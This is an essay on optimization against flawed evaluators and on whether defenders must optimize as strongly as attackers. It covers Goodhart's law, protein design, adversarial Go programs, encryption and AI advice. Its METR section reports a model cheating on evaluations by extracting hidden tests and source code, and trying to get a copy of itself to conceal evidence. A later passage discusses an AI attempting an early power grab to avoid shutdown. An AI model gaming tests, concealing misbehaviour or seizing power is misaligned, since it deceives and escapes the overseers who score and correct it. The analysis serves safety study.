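Keefe and Szostak tested their random proteins physically, keeping only those that bound to the ATP in a column. A laboratory can save a lot of work by training a model on proteins it has already measured, then having a computer search for the sequence the model predicts will perform best. This method, called model-based optimization, evaluates new sequences by the model's predictions, which are sometimes wrong.

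The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) explains why search makes rare mistakes important. A number drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 4 about once in 30,000 draws, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly exceeds 4. Garrabrant emphasizes that any optimization has this effect, with or without an adversary.

A strong search also magnifies small errors in the criterion. Suppose you want the number farthest from 0.499 among numbers drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1. With ten numbers, the answer may be near 0 or near 1, but with a million it will almost certainly be near 1. If you should have measured from 0.501 instead, the right answer was near 0.

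To see what this does to a protein designer, suppose that the quality of random sequences follows the same bell curve. The predictor's error follows another one, independent of the first, and

predicted score = true quality + error.

The best of 100 candidates has a predicted score of about 3.5, and the best of a million about 6.9. Quality and error vary equally, so each makes up half of the score on average, and the true qualities are about 1.8 and 3.4. The predicted scores are too high, but a longer search still finds a better protein.

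Now suppose that one sequence in 10,000 is so unlike the measured proteins that the predictor gives it a score of 10, although it is no better than a random one. A sample of 100 sequences has a 1% chance of including one of these, but a sample of a million includes about 100 of them, and they rank highest.

| How the laboratory chooses | Average true quality without duds | Average true quality with duds |
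|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 candidates | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Best of a million | 3.4 | 0 |
| Random draw from the top 1% of a million | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The last row is Taylor's quantilizer, which beats the strongest search because only one in a hundred of its candidates is a dud. The laboratory can also draw 100 candidates this way, produce the proteins and keep the one that measures best. The expected quality is then about 3.7, because the measurement exposes the duds and corrects the predictor's ordinary errors.

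El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how often very large errors occur in it (the tail of its error distribution). They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the real goal, and strong when it is harmful. In the example, the duds make searching a million sequences harmful.

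### Whether a flawed evaluator is an opponent

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal:

- **Regressional:** Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. This is the easiest kind to correct, and in the example without duds the laboratory need only halve each predicted score.
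- **Extremal:** The search reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as with the duds. This is harder to anticipate, because everything may look fine until the search becomes strong enough.
- **Causal:** Acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal. For example, a drug that stopped cancer cells from releasing PSA would lower a patient's reading without shrinking his tumour.
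- **Adversarial:** An agent with different goals breaks the link. Before a scandal in 2008, some Chinese milk suppliers added melamine, a chemical rich in nitrogen, to watered-down milk, because the usual test estimates protein from nitrogen.

Only the adversarial variant needs another agent. A fixed predictor is not an opponent under the definition used here, since it has no aims, doesn't respond, and doesn't choose actions to make anyone fail. The task has only one of the four properties, that the worst case counts, and the laboratory finds that case through its own search.

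An evaluator can respond to a search without being an opponent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes systems that change the thing they are learning about, such as a recommendation program whose suggestions alter what its users like. Similarly, a laboratory might retrain its predictor whenever a candidate the predictor favored fails a test. The predictor then changes in response to the search, but it becomes more accurate.

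According to the argument about opponents, extreme optimization is needed because there is a rival. But when the evaluator is flawed, extreme optimization gives worse results than mild optimization. Maier and colleagues want to limit how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI, since nobody can know in advance where the measure will stop tracking the goal.

A protein laboratory can find that point by making a few proteins at each stage of the search and stopping when measurements and predictions diverge. The point is much harder to find when the goal is something like satisfying human preferences, because no laboratory test can settle whether a system has satisfied them.

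### Solvers that cheat

A program that searches protein sequences can exploit the predictor's errors but can't open the predictor's files, whereas an AI agent working on a computer can sometimes open them.

The research organization METR (2026) measures the length of tasks that an AI system fails half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

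METR's estimate depends on how it scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester leaves out the four tasks. Leaving them out also leaves only six tasks to judge the model on, which is partly why METR's middle estimate is so uncertain. METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. It also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

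For METR, the testing had become adversarial, even though the model had no opponent in these tasks and the hidden tests never changed to make it fail. One overlooked weakness was enough to spoil a result, and if METR fixed it, the model could look for another. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, and in some of them the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

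It is less clear that the model was METR's opponent in the full sense, since a model can try to get a high score without trying to make METR fail, like the farmer's neighbour who takes water for his own fields. In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI agents that had left a different test environment seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were being scored.

METR is somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI caught this behaviour, because worse tendencies would probably show up too. It would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

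### Rival scientists

Scientists compete with each other even when they study only nature. The first group to publish a discovery gets most of the credit, a grant that goes to one laboratory isn't available to another, and the referee who judges a paper may be working on the same problem. A scientist's success therefore depends partly on how rivals do, which gives researchers a reason to keep unpublished results to themselves.

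Competition for jobs has raised the number of papers researchers need to get hired. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures showing that young evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, while those hired in 2013 had published 22. Some researchers try to manipulate the measures used to judge them. To show how easy this was, one group put six fake papers on a university server, each full of references to the group's own work, and its members' citation scores on Google Scholar rose dramatically.

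Smaldino and McElreath argue that science can get worse without any cheating. Their main example is statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. They collected 44 reviews of published studies in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it hadn't improved over that period, although statisticians had been complaining about low power since 1962.

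Small studies persist because they can be a good way to get published. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true, and a test gives a positive result for 5% of the false ones. A laboratory needs about 390 people in each of two groups to detect a small effect with 80% power. With about 80 in each group, it has only 24% power, but it can test five times as many hypotheses with the same total number of people.

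| | Large studies | Small studies |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses tested | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| True effects found | 80 | 120 |
| False positives | 45 | 225 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 36% | 65% |

If journals publish only positive results, the laboratory with small studies publishes 345 papers and the other publishes 125. The laboratory with small studies also finds more true effects, but readers can't tell these from its 225 false ones.

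In Smaldino and McElreath's computer model, laboratories that publish more are more likely to have their methods copied and their students hired. Every scientist in the model is honest, yet methods deteriorate and false discoveries become more common. Requiring some replication slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In a 2023 correction, Smaldino and McElreath reported a coding error in the replication part of the model, which they say doesn't affect their conclusions. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* describes another model, by Higginson and Munafò, in which research groups do best for their careers by running small studies with a statistical power of only 10 to 40%.

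Hiring committees select for weak methods without anyone intending it, much as a drug selects for resistant cells. The scientists are rivals, but most aren't trying to make the others fail. The damage comes from many people trying to satisfy the same flawed evaluator.

Changing the evaluator may therefore help more than asking scientists to behave better. Journals accept *registered reports* based on the research plan, before anyone knows the results. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* cites a finding that these reports contain far more negative results than the rest of the literature. A lottery among sound grant proposals would also weaken the link between publishing a lot and getting funded.

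### Which of these a laboratory can remove

| Source of difficulty | Adversarial properties | Can the laboratory remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, viruses and tumours that adapt | Response, and often the worst case | Only by choosing a different target |
| A fixed predictor with errors | Worst case | Mostly, by testing the results directly |
| A solver that can tamper with its score | Response, worst case and hidden information | Partly, by isolating the scorer |
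| Rivals for jobs, grants and credit | Relative success, and sometimes hidden information | For a single task, but not for the profession |

Adaptation is part of the difficulty of treating and preventing disease, though more for some diseases than for others. The measles vaccines of the 1960s would still work today, while manufacturers have to update the flu vaccine most years. A laboratory can give an AI system a part of the work in which nothing adapts, such as designing a molecule that binds to a given protein, but adaptation becomes a problem again once patients take the drug.

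Whether a protein works doesn't depend on the predictor, so the predictor's errors aren't part of the scientific problem. A laboratory can measure the protein instead of using the predictor, or use the predictor only to choose what to measure. Measuring takes time and materials, and some results, such as the effects of a treatment ten years later, can't be tested quickly.

Competition between scientists comes from how institutions hand out rewards. A laboratory that asks an AI system for a publishable paper brings this competition into the task, along with the incentive to run weak studies. The laboratory can instead ask for a well-powered test of one hypothesis and accept either result, though it can't do much about a rival laboratory publishing first.

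Choosing a better task is not enough to prevent cheating. A laboratory can also keep the scorer on a separate machine and check surprising successes by hand. An agent that runs its own experiments and reports the results has many more ways to interfere with its scoring than AlphaProof, which could only write proofs. A capable agent may need only one overlooked file to cheat, so a laboratory that gives an agent this much freedom has to protect its measurements.

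## Whether defenders must optimize as strongly as attackers

Defenders can have bounded aims. A laboratory that protects its measurements from a cheating agent wants only correct scores, a hospital wants to keep its records private, and a country wants to keep its border where it is. Some people argue that mild optimization is still not enough for these defenders, because they will lose to any attacker who optimizes more strongly.

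### The case against a mild defender

Some argue that a mild optimizer loses when a strong one attacks it. On this view, because the world has many governments, companies and AI developers, somebody will optimize strongly, and everyone else will have to do the same or lose what they have. Mild optimization therefore lasts only where nobody threatens it.

Suppose one in a million possible attacks would get past a defence. An attacker who tries a thousand at random has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while an attacker who tries ten million is almost certain to. So a defence that withstands a weak search can fail against a stronger one.

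This calculation assumes that some attack works, since otherwise a longer search finds nothing. The argument also assumes that defenders must respond to each attack by optimizing when it happens, and that the side that optimizes more wins.

### Defences that cost little

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. An attacker can try every possible key. Adding a bit to the key takes the defender almost no extra work and doubles the number of keys to try.

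The American government's 1977 encryption standard, DES, used 56-bit keys. In 1998 a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. AES, which replaced DES, uses keys of at least 128 bits. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Using 256-bit keys instead adds about 40% to the defender's computation and multiplies the attacker's search by 2¹²⁸.

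If attackers' computers become a million times faster, the defender needs only about 20 more bits (log₂ 10⁶). The defender has to respond to the attacker, but each added bit doubles the attacker's work while adding only a small, fixed amount to the defender's.

Designing AES took strong optimization. The American standards agency asked cryptographers around the world for proposals in 1997, received 15 that qualified, and let the competitors spend years trying to break one another's designs before it chose a Belgian one in 2000. But a phone that encrypts a message with AES today only runs the finished algorithm, without searching for anything. A mild optimizer can therefore use a defence that strong optimizers designed and tested.

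Nobody has proved that AES has no shortcut, and some older ciphers do have one. A large quantum computer would break the most common methods of exchanging keys, so NIST published replacements in 2024. Attackers rarely guess keys, because it is easier to steal one, trick its owner or find a mistake in the software.

Programmers can rule out many such mistakes with a proof that a computer checks. In 2009 Australian researchers finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification for every possible input. Writing its 8,700 lines of code took about two person-years, and the proof took about twenty, including work on the tools. In 2015 hackers hired to test a robot helicopter running seL4 started with control of one part of its computer but could not break into the rest.

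A proof like this lets a defender solve the problem without competing against an attacker. The attacker may choose the worst input, but the proof covers every input, and the code doesn't change in response to the mathematician's work. The proof still depends on its assumptions. It doesn't cover a dishonest employee, for example, and it assumes that the processor works as described. In 2018 researchers reported flaws in most modern processors that could let one program read another's data.

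Ventilation is a passive defence against airborne disease. It works without anyone knowing which germ is in the air, so an attacker gains nothing by keeping the germ secret. Suppose an infected person gives off ten infectious doses an hour in a room supplied with 100 cubic metres of fresh air an hour, and everyone breathes half a cubic metre an hour. In two hours, each of the others breathes in an average of 10 × 0.5 × 2/100 = 0.1 doses, for which a standard formula gives an infection risk of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. With six times as much fresh air, the risk falls to about 1.7%.

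Ventilation doesn't scale as well as encryption, though. If an attacker designed a germ that made infected people give off ten times as many infectious doses, a building would need ten times as much clean air to keep the risk the same, and ventilation would not stop a germ that spreads through water. Such measures matter because the alternative, finding a cure for each new agent, may favour the attacker. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

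### Go programs that lose to weaker players

Some defenders can't prove their defence correct, because they have to make good decisions in more situations than anyone can list. Such a defence can fail badly even when it is very strong on average, as Go programs show.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and it learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, but it loses to human amateurs.

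These results show that the side that optimizes more can still lose. KataGo had far more training than its attacker and is a far better player by any ordinary measure. But a rating measures results against typical opponents. If KataGo misjudges a kind of position that comes up in one game in 10,000, its rating will hardly suffer, but an opponent who can steer the game into that kind of position may win nearly every time.

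Go ought to be an easy place to fix this weakness, since the rules limit what an attacker can do and human novices can quickly learn to defend against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three remedies. These included training on examples of the weakness, which KataGo's developer had already done, and nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The table gives some of the results, with the amount of search the defender did before each move. About 64 steps of search are enough for KataGo to be superhuman.

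| Defending program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any remedy | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defenders learned to beat the attackers they had trained against but not new ones. One new attacker won 81% of the time after using less than 5% as much computing power as the defender's training. Another used 26% as much and won 42% of the time, and in a different test it beat the same defender 90% of the time. The third remedy, a different type of neural network, produced a program that played at professional level but still lost to the same kind of attack.

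More search by the defender lowered the attackers' win rates, and the later defenders were harder to beat when they searched a lot. But most of the successful attacks exploited variations of the weakness that Wang and colleagues had found. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that only meets opponents with the same weaknesses may never learn to fix them.

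The attackers could practise as much as they liked against an unchanging copy of the defender, which real attackers may not be able to do. Some defences don't require a stronger optimizer than the attacker. A bank can limit how often a stranger can test its fraud detector, which takes away some of the attacker's advantage without improving the detector. A person who knows KataGo's weakness could also watch its games and step in.

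FAR.AI, the research organization behind much of this work, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that ordinary software has become much harder to break into over the years, while machine learning systems remain easy to exploit. The essay gave a 20% chance that the problem will be solved before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never will be. These figures are guesses, and they assume a low bar for a solution. An AI that attackers could always trick into giving them 10% more in a trade would count as robust, as long as nobody could use its mistakes to cause a catastrophe. A defender that can tolerate small losses doesn't need to be impossible to exploit.

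### When more effort on both sides helps the defender

Whether a defender can close every gap depends partly on how much both sides spend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) compares an invasion with a search for flaws in software.

Suppose the attacker in the invasion can strike at any of ten points on a border, and the defender doesn't know which. At each point, at most one division can fight for each side, and an attacking division can overcome half a division of defenders. The defender spreads its troops evenly, and the attacker concentrates its own.

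In the software case, an attacker and a defender search the same program independently for flaws. The attacker can use only those that the defender hasn't found and fixed. If there are *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, the average number left for the attacker to use is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

The table shows what happens when both sides increase their effort equally. Effort is measured in divisions for the invasion and in flaws found, out of ten, for the software.

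| Effort by each side | Divisions that break through | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, who gets better at finding flaws the defender has missed. Later it helps the defender, who eventually fixes every flaw. Once the defender has found and fixed all ten, the attacker can search a thousand times as hard and still find nothing to use. In this model, a defender has to match the attacker's effort only until every flaw is fixed.

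Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must win there, and it must be possible to cover every point. If the defender spends less than full coverage requires, the attacker must be likely to find a gap, and a gap must be worth something to him. They illustrate the problem of gaps with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border. Germany went around it in 1940, and France might have closed the gap if it had spent more.

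Missile defence probably doesn't meet the conditions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, an interceptor works 80% of the time, and half of the missiles that get through hit the ship. On average, ten missiles hit if each side fires 100, and twenty hit if each side fires 200. The ship could fire more interceptors per missile, but only up to a point, because they would get in one another's way.

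Software also keeps changing, so a company that fixes 50 flaws a year while its programmers add 60 will never fix them all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the later advantage to defence depends on organizations paying for it. If a small business spends nothing on security, the attacker needs only a little effort, even if higher spending might favour defence.

The balance also differs between kinds of attack. According to a summary of research on cyber operations from Harvard's Belfer Center, it makes sense to discuss the balance only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries. Stealing a company's file and disabling a power station both involve hacking, but one may be much easier to prevent than the other.

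### Copying the attacker's strategy

A defender who can't close every gap may be able to copy the attacker's strategy. In the game of Hex, an extra stone never hurts a player, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy to win. Both players can't win, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. Paul Christiano (2019) applies a similar idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one with goals that people don't share) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy for gaining about as much influence. Under this assumption, if people start with most of the world's resources, they should be able to keep most of them.

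A defender can copy a strategy with little optimization after seeing it, as China did when it matched American tariffs. But if the first use is decisive, the defender has to find the strategy beforehand, so mild optimization isn't always safe. If finding the strategy takes 40 bits of selection, the defender needs a system that can apply that much.

A large lead in resources may make up for somewhat weaker optimization. Suppose people control 99 units of resources and an unaligned AI controls one, but the people use theirs only a tenth as well. If influence is divided in proportion to effective resources, as in Tullock's lottery, the people's share is 9.9/(9.9 + 1), or about 91%, instead of 99%. But if a single clever move can decide the contest, the same lead may help very little.

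Wei Dai, a frequent participant in discussions of AI alignment, replied that an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that understands what the user really wants and pursues it with superhuman skill. He added that unaligned AIs could exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that an AI can respect its user's wishes without being given narrow instructions. The user might tell the AI to acquire influence that the user could later use for any purpose, and the AI might gather resources whose value the user can't judge.

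That answer makes the defender more competitive, but it gives the defender's AI a broad goal that it could pursue forcefully. Christiano thus gives up much of what someone would want from a mild optimizer. He worried more about people who would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

Strategy-stealing can also fail when both sides optimize perfectly. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* gives an example in which two players, A and B, take turns and can each press a button, pass or surrender. A player who presses the button has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise both lose. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. B values only its own victory, at 3. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2, since A prefers B's victory to both losing.

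A moves first. If A passes, B will press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A then gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Pressing first would give A 1.8, but surrendering gives A 2, so A surrenders. B wins the whole game although both had the same button. A loses because A minds a disaster more than B does, and no further optimization would help.

### Defending the world

In a 2022 essay, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued that well-behaved AIs would have trouble stopping an out-of-control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He reasoned that the well-behaved AIs' owners would keep them within laws and customs that the other AI could ignore.

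*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives the example of an AI that guards a house. It can't just wait for burglars, because another AI might cut off the power or destroy its computer from a distance. To make the house truly safe, the AI would have to watch and control a very large part of the world, perhaps all of it. Even this limited goal would then lead the AI to seek power without limit, as it did for the AI whose goal was to be certain that one car was pink.

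People guard their homes by buying locks, accepting a small chance of burglary and sharing the cost of a police force. A battery would protect a guard from a power cut without giving the guard control over the power station. Thiessen's reasoning is much stronger for attacks that nobody could recover from, such as a disease that killed almost everyone, because a defender can't accept even one of those. Deterrence also does little to prevent such attacks if the attacker doesn't mind dying.

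The number of attacks also matters. Suppose each attempt to cause a catastrophe has a 1% chance of success. After 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if defenders learn enough from every failed attempt to halve the next one's chance of success, the chance that any attempt succeeds stays below 2%, however many there are.

Defenders might get to practice against early attempts that are likely to fail. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that an AI might try to seize power early, with little hope of success, if it expected its developers to shut it down or replace it. An AI that was overconfident or misunderstood its position might do the same. These attempts would warn people while people could still respond. An AI that waited until it was sure of winning would give no such warning.

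### Advice that both sides can read

If defenders can't match an attacker on their own, a very capable AI could advise them. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, ask whether such advice can help defenders without helping attackers. In their model, the two sides have directly opposed interests and limited computing power, and the AI doesn't know which of them is asking. They prove that the AI can't always tell the defender her best strategy without also enabling the attacker to work out his.

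The farmer and his hostile neighbour show why. Suppose an adviser publishes the farmer's best strategy, which is to plant sorghum six times in seven and maize once in seven. The neighbour wants to make the water scarce with a probability *q* that leaves the farmer no better crop to switch to. He only has to make sorghum and maize equally profitable:

40*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 20*q* + 80(1 − *q*).

This gives *q* = 5/7. Finding the farmer's strategy required solving a linear program, but once the neighbour has it, he only needs to solve an equation. With thousands of crops he would have many equations, which computers can solve by splitting the work among many processors. Most theorists doubt that computers can always solve linear programs this way.

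Under the theorem, public advice can still help the defender. If both follow the advice, the farmer makes about 37 on average. If he used to plant rice every year and lose it all, the advice helps him a lot, even though his neighbour has read it too. If the neighbour had been the one making mistakes, the same advice would hurt the farmer.

In another of their examples, an attacker and a defender each choose one of two places to look for a treasure and split it if they choose the same one. Without advice, each gets half on average. If only the defender knows where the treasure is, she gets three quarters on average, but if both know, each gets half. Mattsson and colleagues suggest several remedies, including vetting users, asking questions that an attacker would find hard to answer, and encrypting advice so that only the defender can read it. An attacker may still pretend to be a defender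 if the advice is worth the effort.

Some knowledge helps defenders more than attackers, even when everyone has it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that publishing a program's code helps its defenders more than it helps hackers. Flaws in software are hard to keep secret anyway, and publicity encourages programmers to fix them. By contrast, an army that published a map of its minefields would learn little from the public and help its enemy a lot.

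### Early access for defenders

AI companies have begun to vet users. Mattsson and colleagues cite OpenAI and Anthropic, which initially released some of their strongest models only to approved parties. Anthropic began its programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026 to help secure critical software.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows how much early access to a new AI tool could help. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds ten with its existing tools. The new tool lets whoever has it find 50.

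| Who has the tool | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 |
| Only the attacker | 45 |
| Both | 25 |
| Only the defender | 5 |

The attacker does better when both sides have the tool than when neither does. A tool that found all 100 flaws would leave the attacker with none. A head start helps the defender more if AI tools tend to find the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe think they might. If the attacker's tool finds only the 50 flaws that the defender has already found and fixed, the attacker gains nothing, though the other 50 remain.

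In this example, a defender who refuses the tool is in serious trouble once attackers have it. Much of the world's software is old, and replacing it with verified software would take years, so its owners may have no other defence that works in time. But a defender could avoid much of the problem by disconnecting a machine from the internet or removing unused features. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cybersecurity, argues that the net advantage isn't predetermined and depends partly on choices about research and deployment.

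The companies' decisions to give approved users the strongest AI first are weak evidence that defenders need it. Early access also lets a company earn money from a model it considers too dangerous to release publicly, and learn how people use it. Nobody can observe how the same defenders would have done with only weaker tools, and early access provides little evidence about defence outside software.

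A defender can use a strong tool without being a strong optimizer. A company that installs a security update benefits from somebody else's long search without running one. A company that has an AI examine one program for a week uses a lot of optimization, but the search is bounded. The program doesn't change in response, and the company can decide beforehand when to stop and which fixes to install. The model may still be capable of far more, and whoever controls it could point it at someone else's software, so the danger comes partly from access to the model, not only from how the defender uses it.

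An AI that guards a network day and night comes closer to needing as much optimization as the attacker it faces. It has to respond to someone who is also responding to it, perhaps faster than people can approve each step. Its owners can still limit it to their own machines, letting it disconnect a computer but not break into the attacker's. These limits may let some attackers escape and try again, but they also reduce the harm the AI can do if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it.
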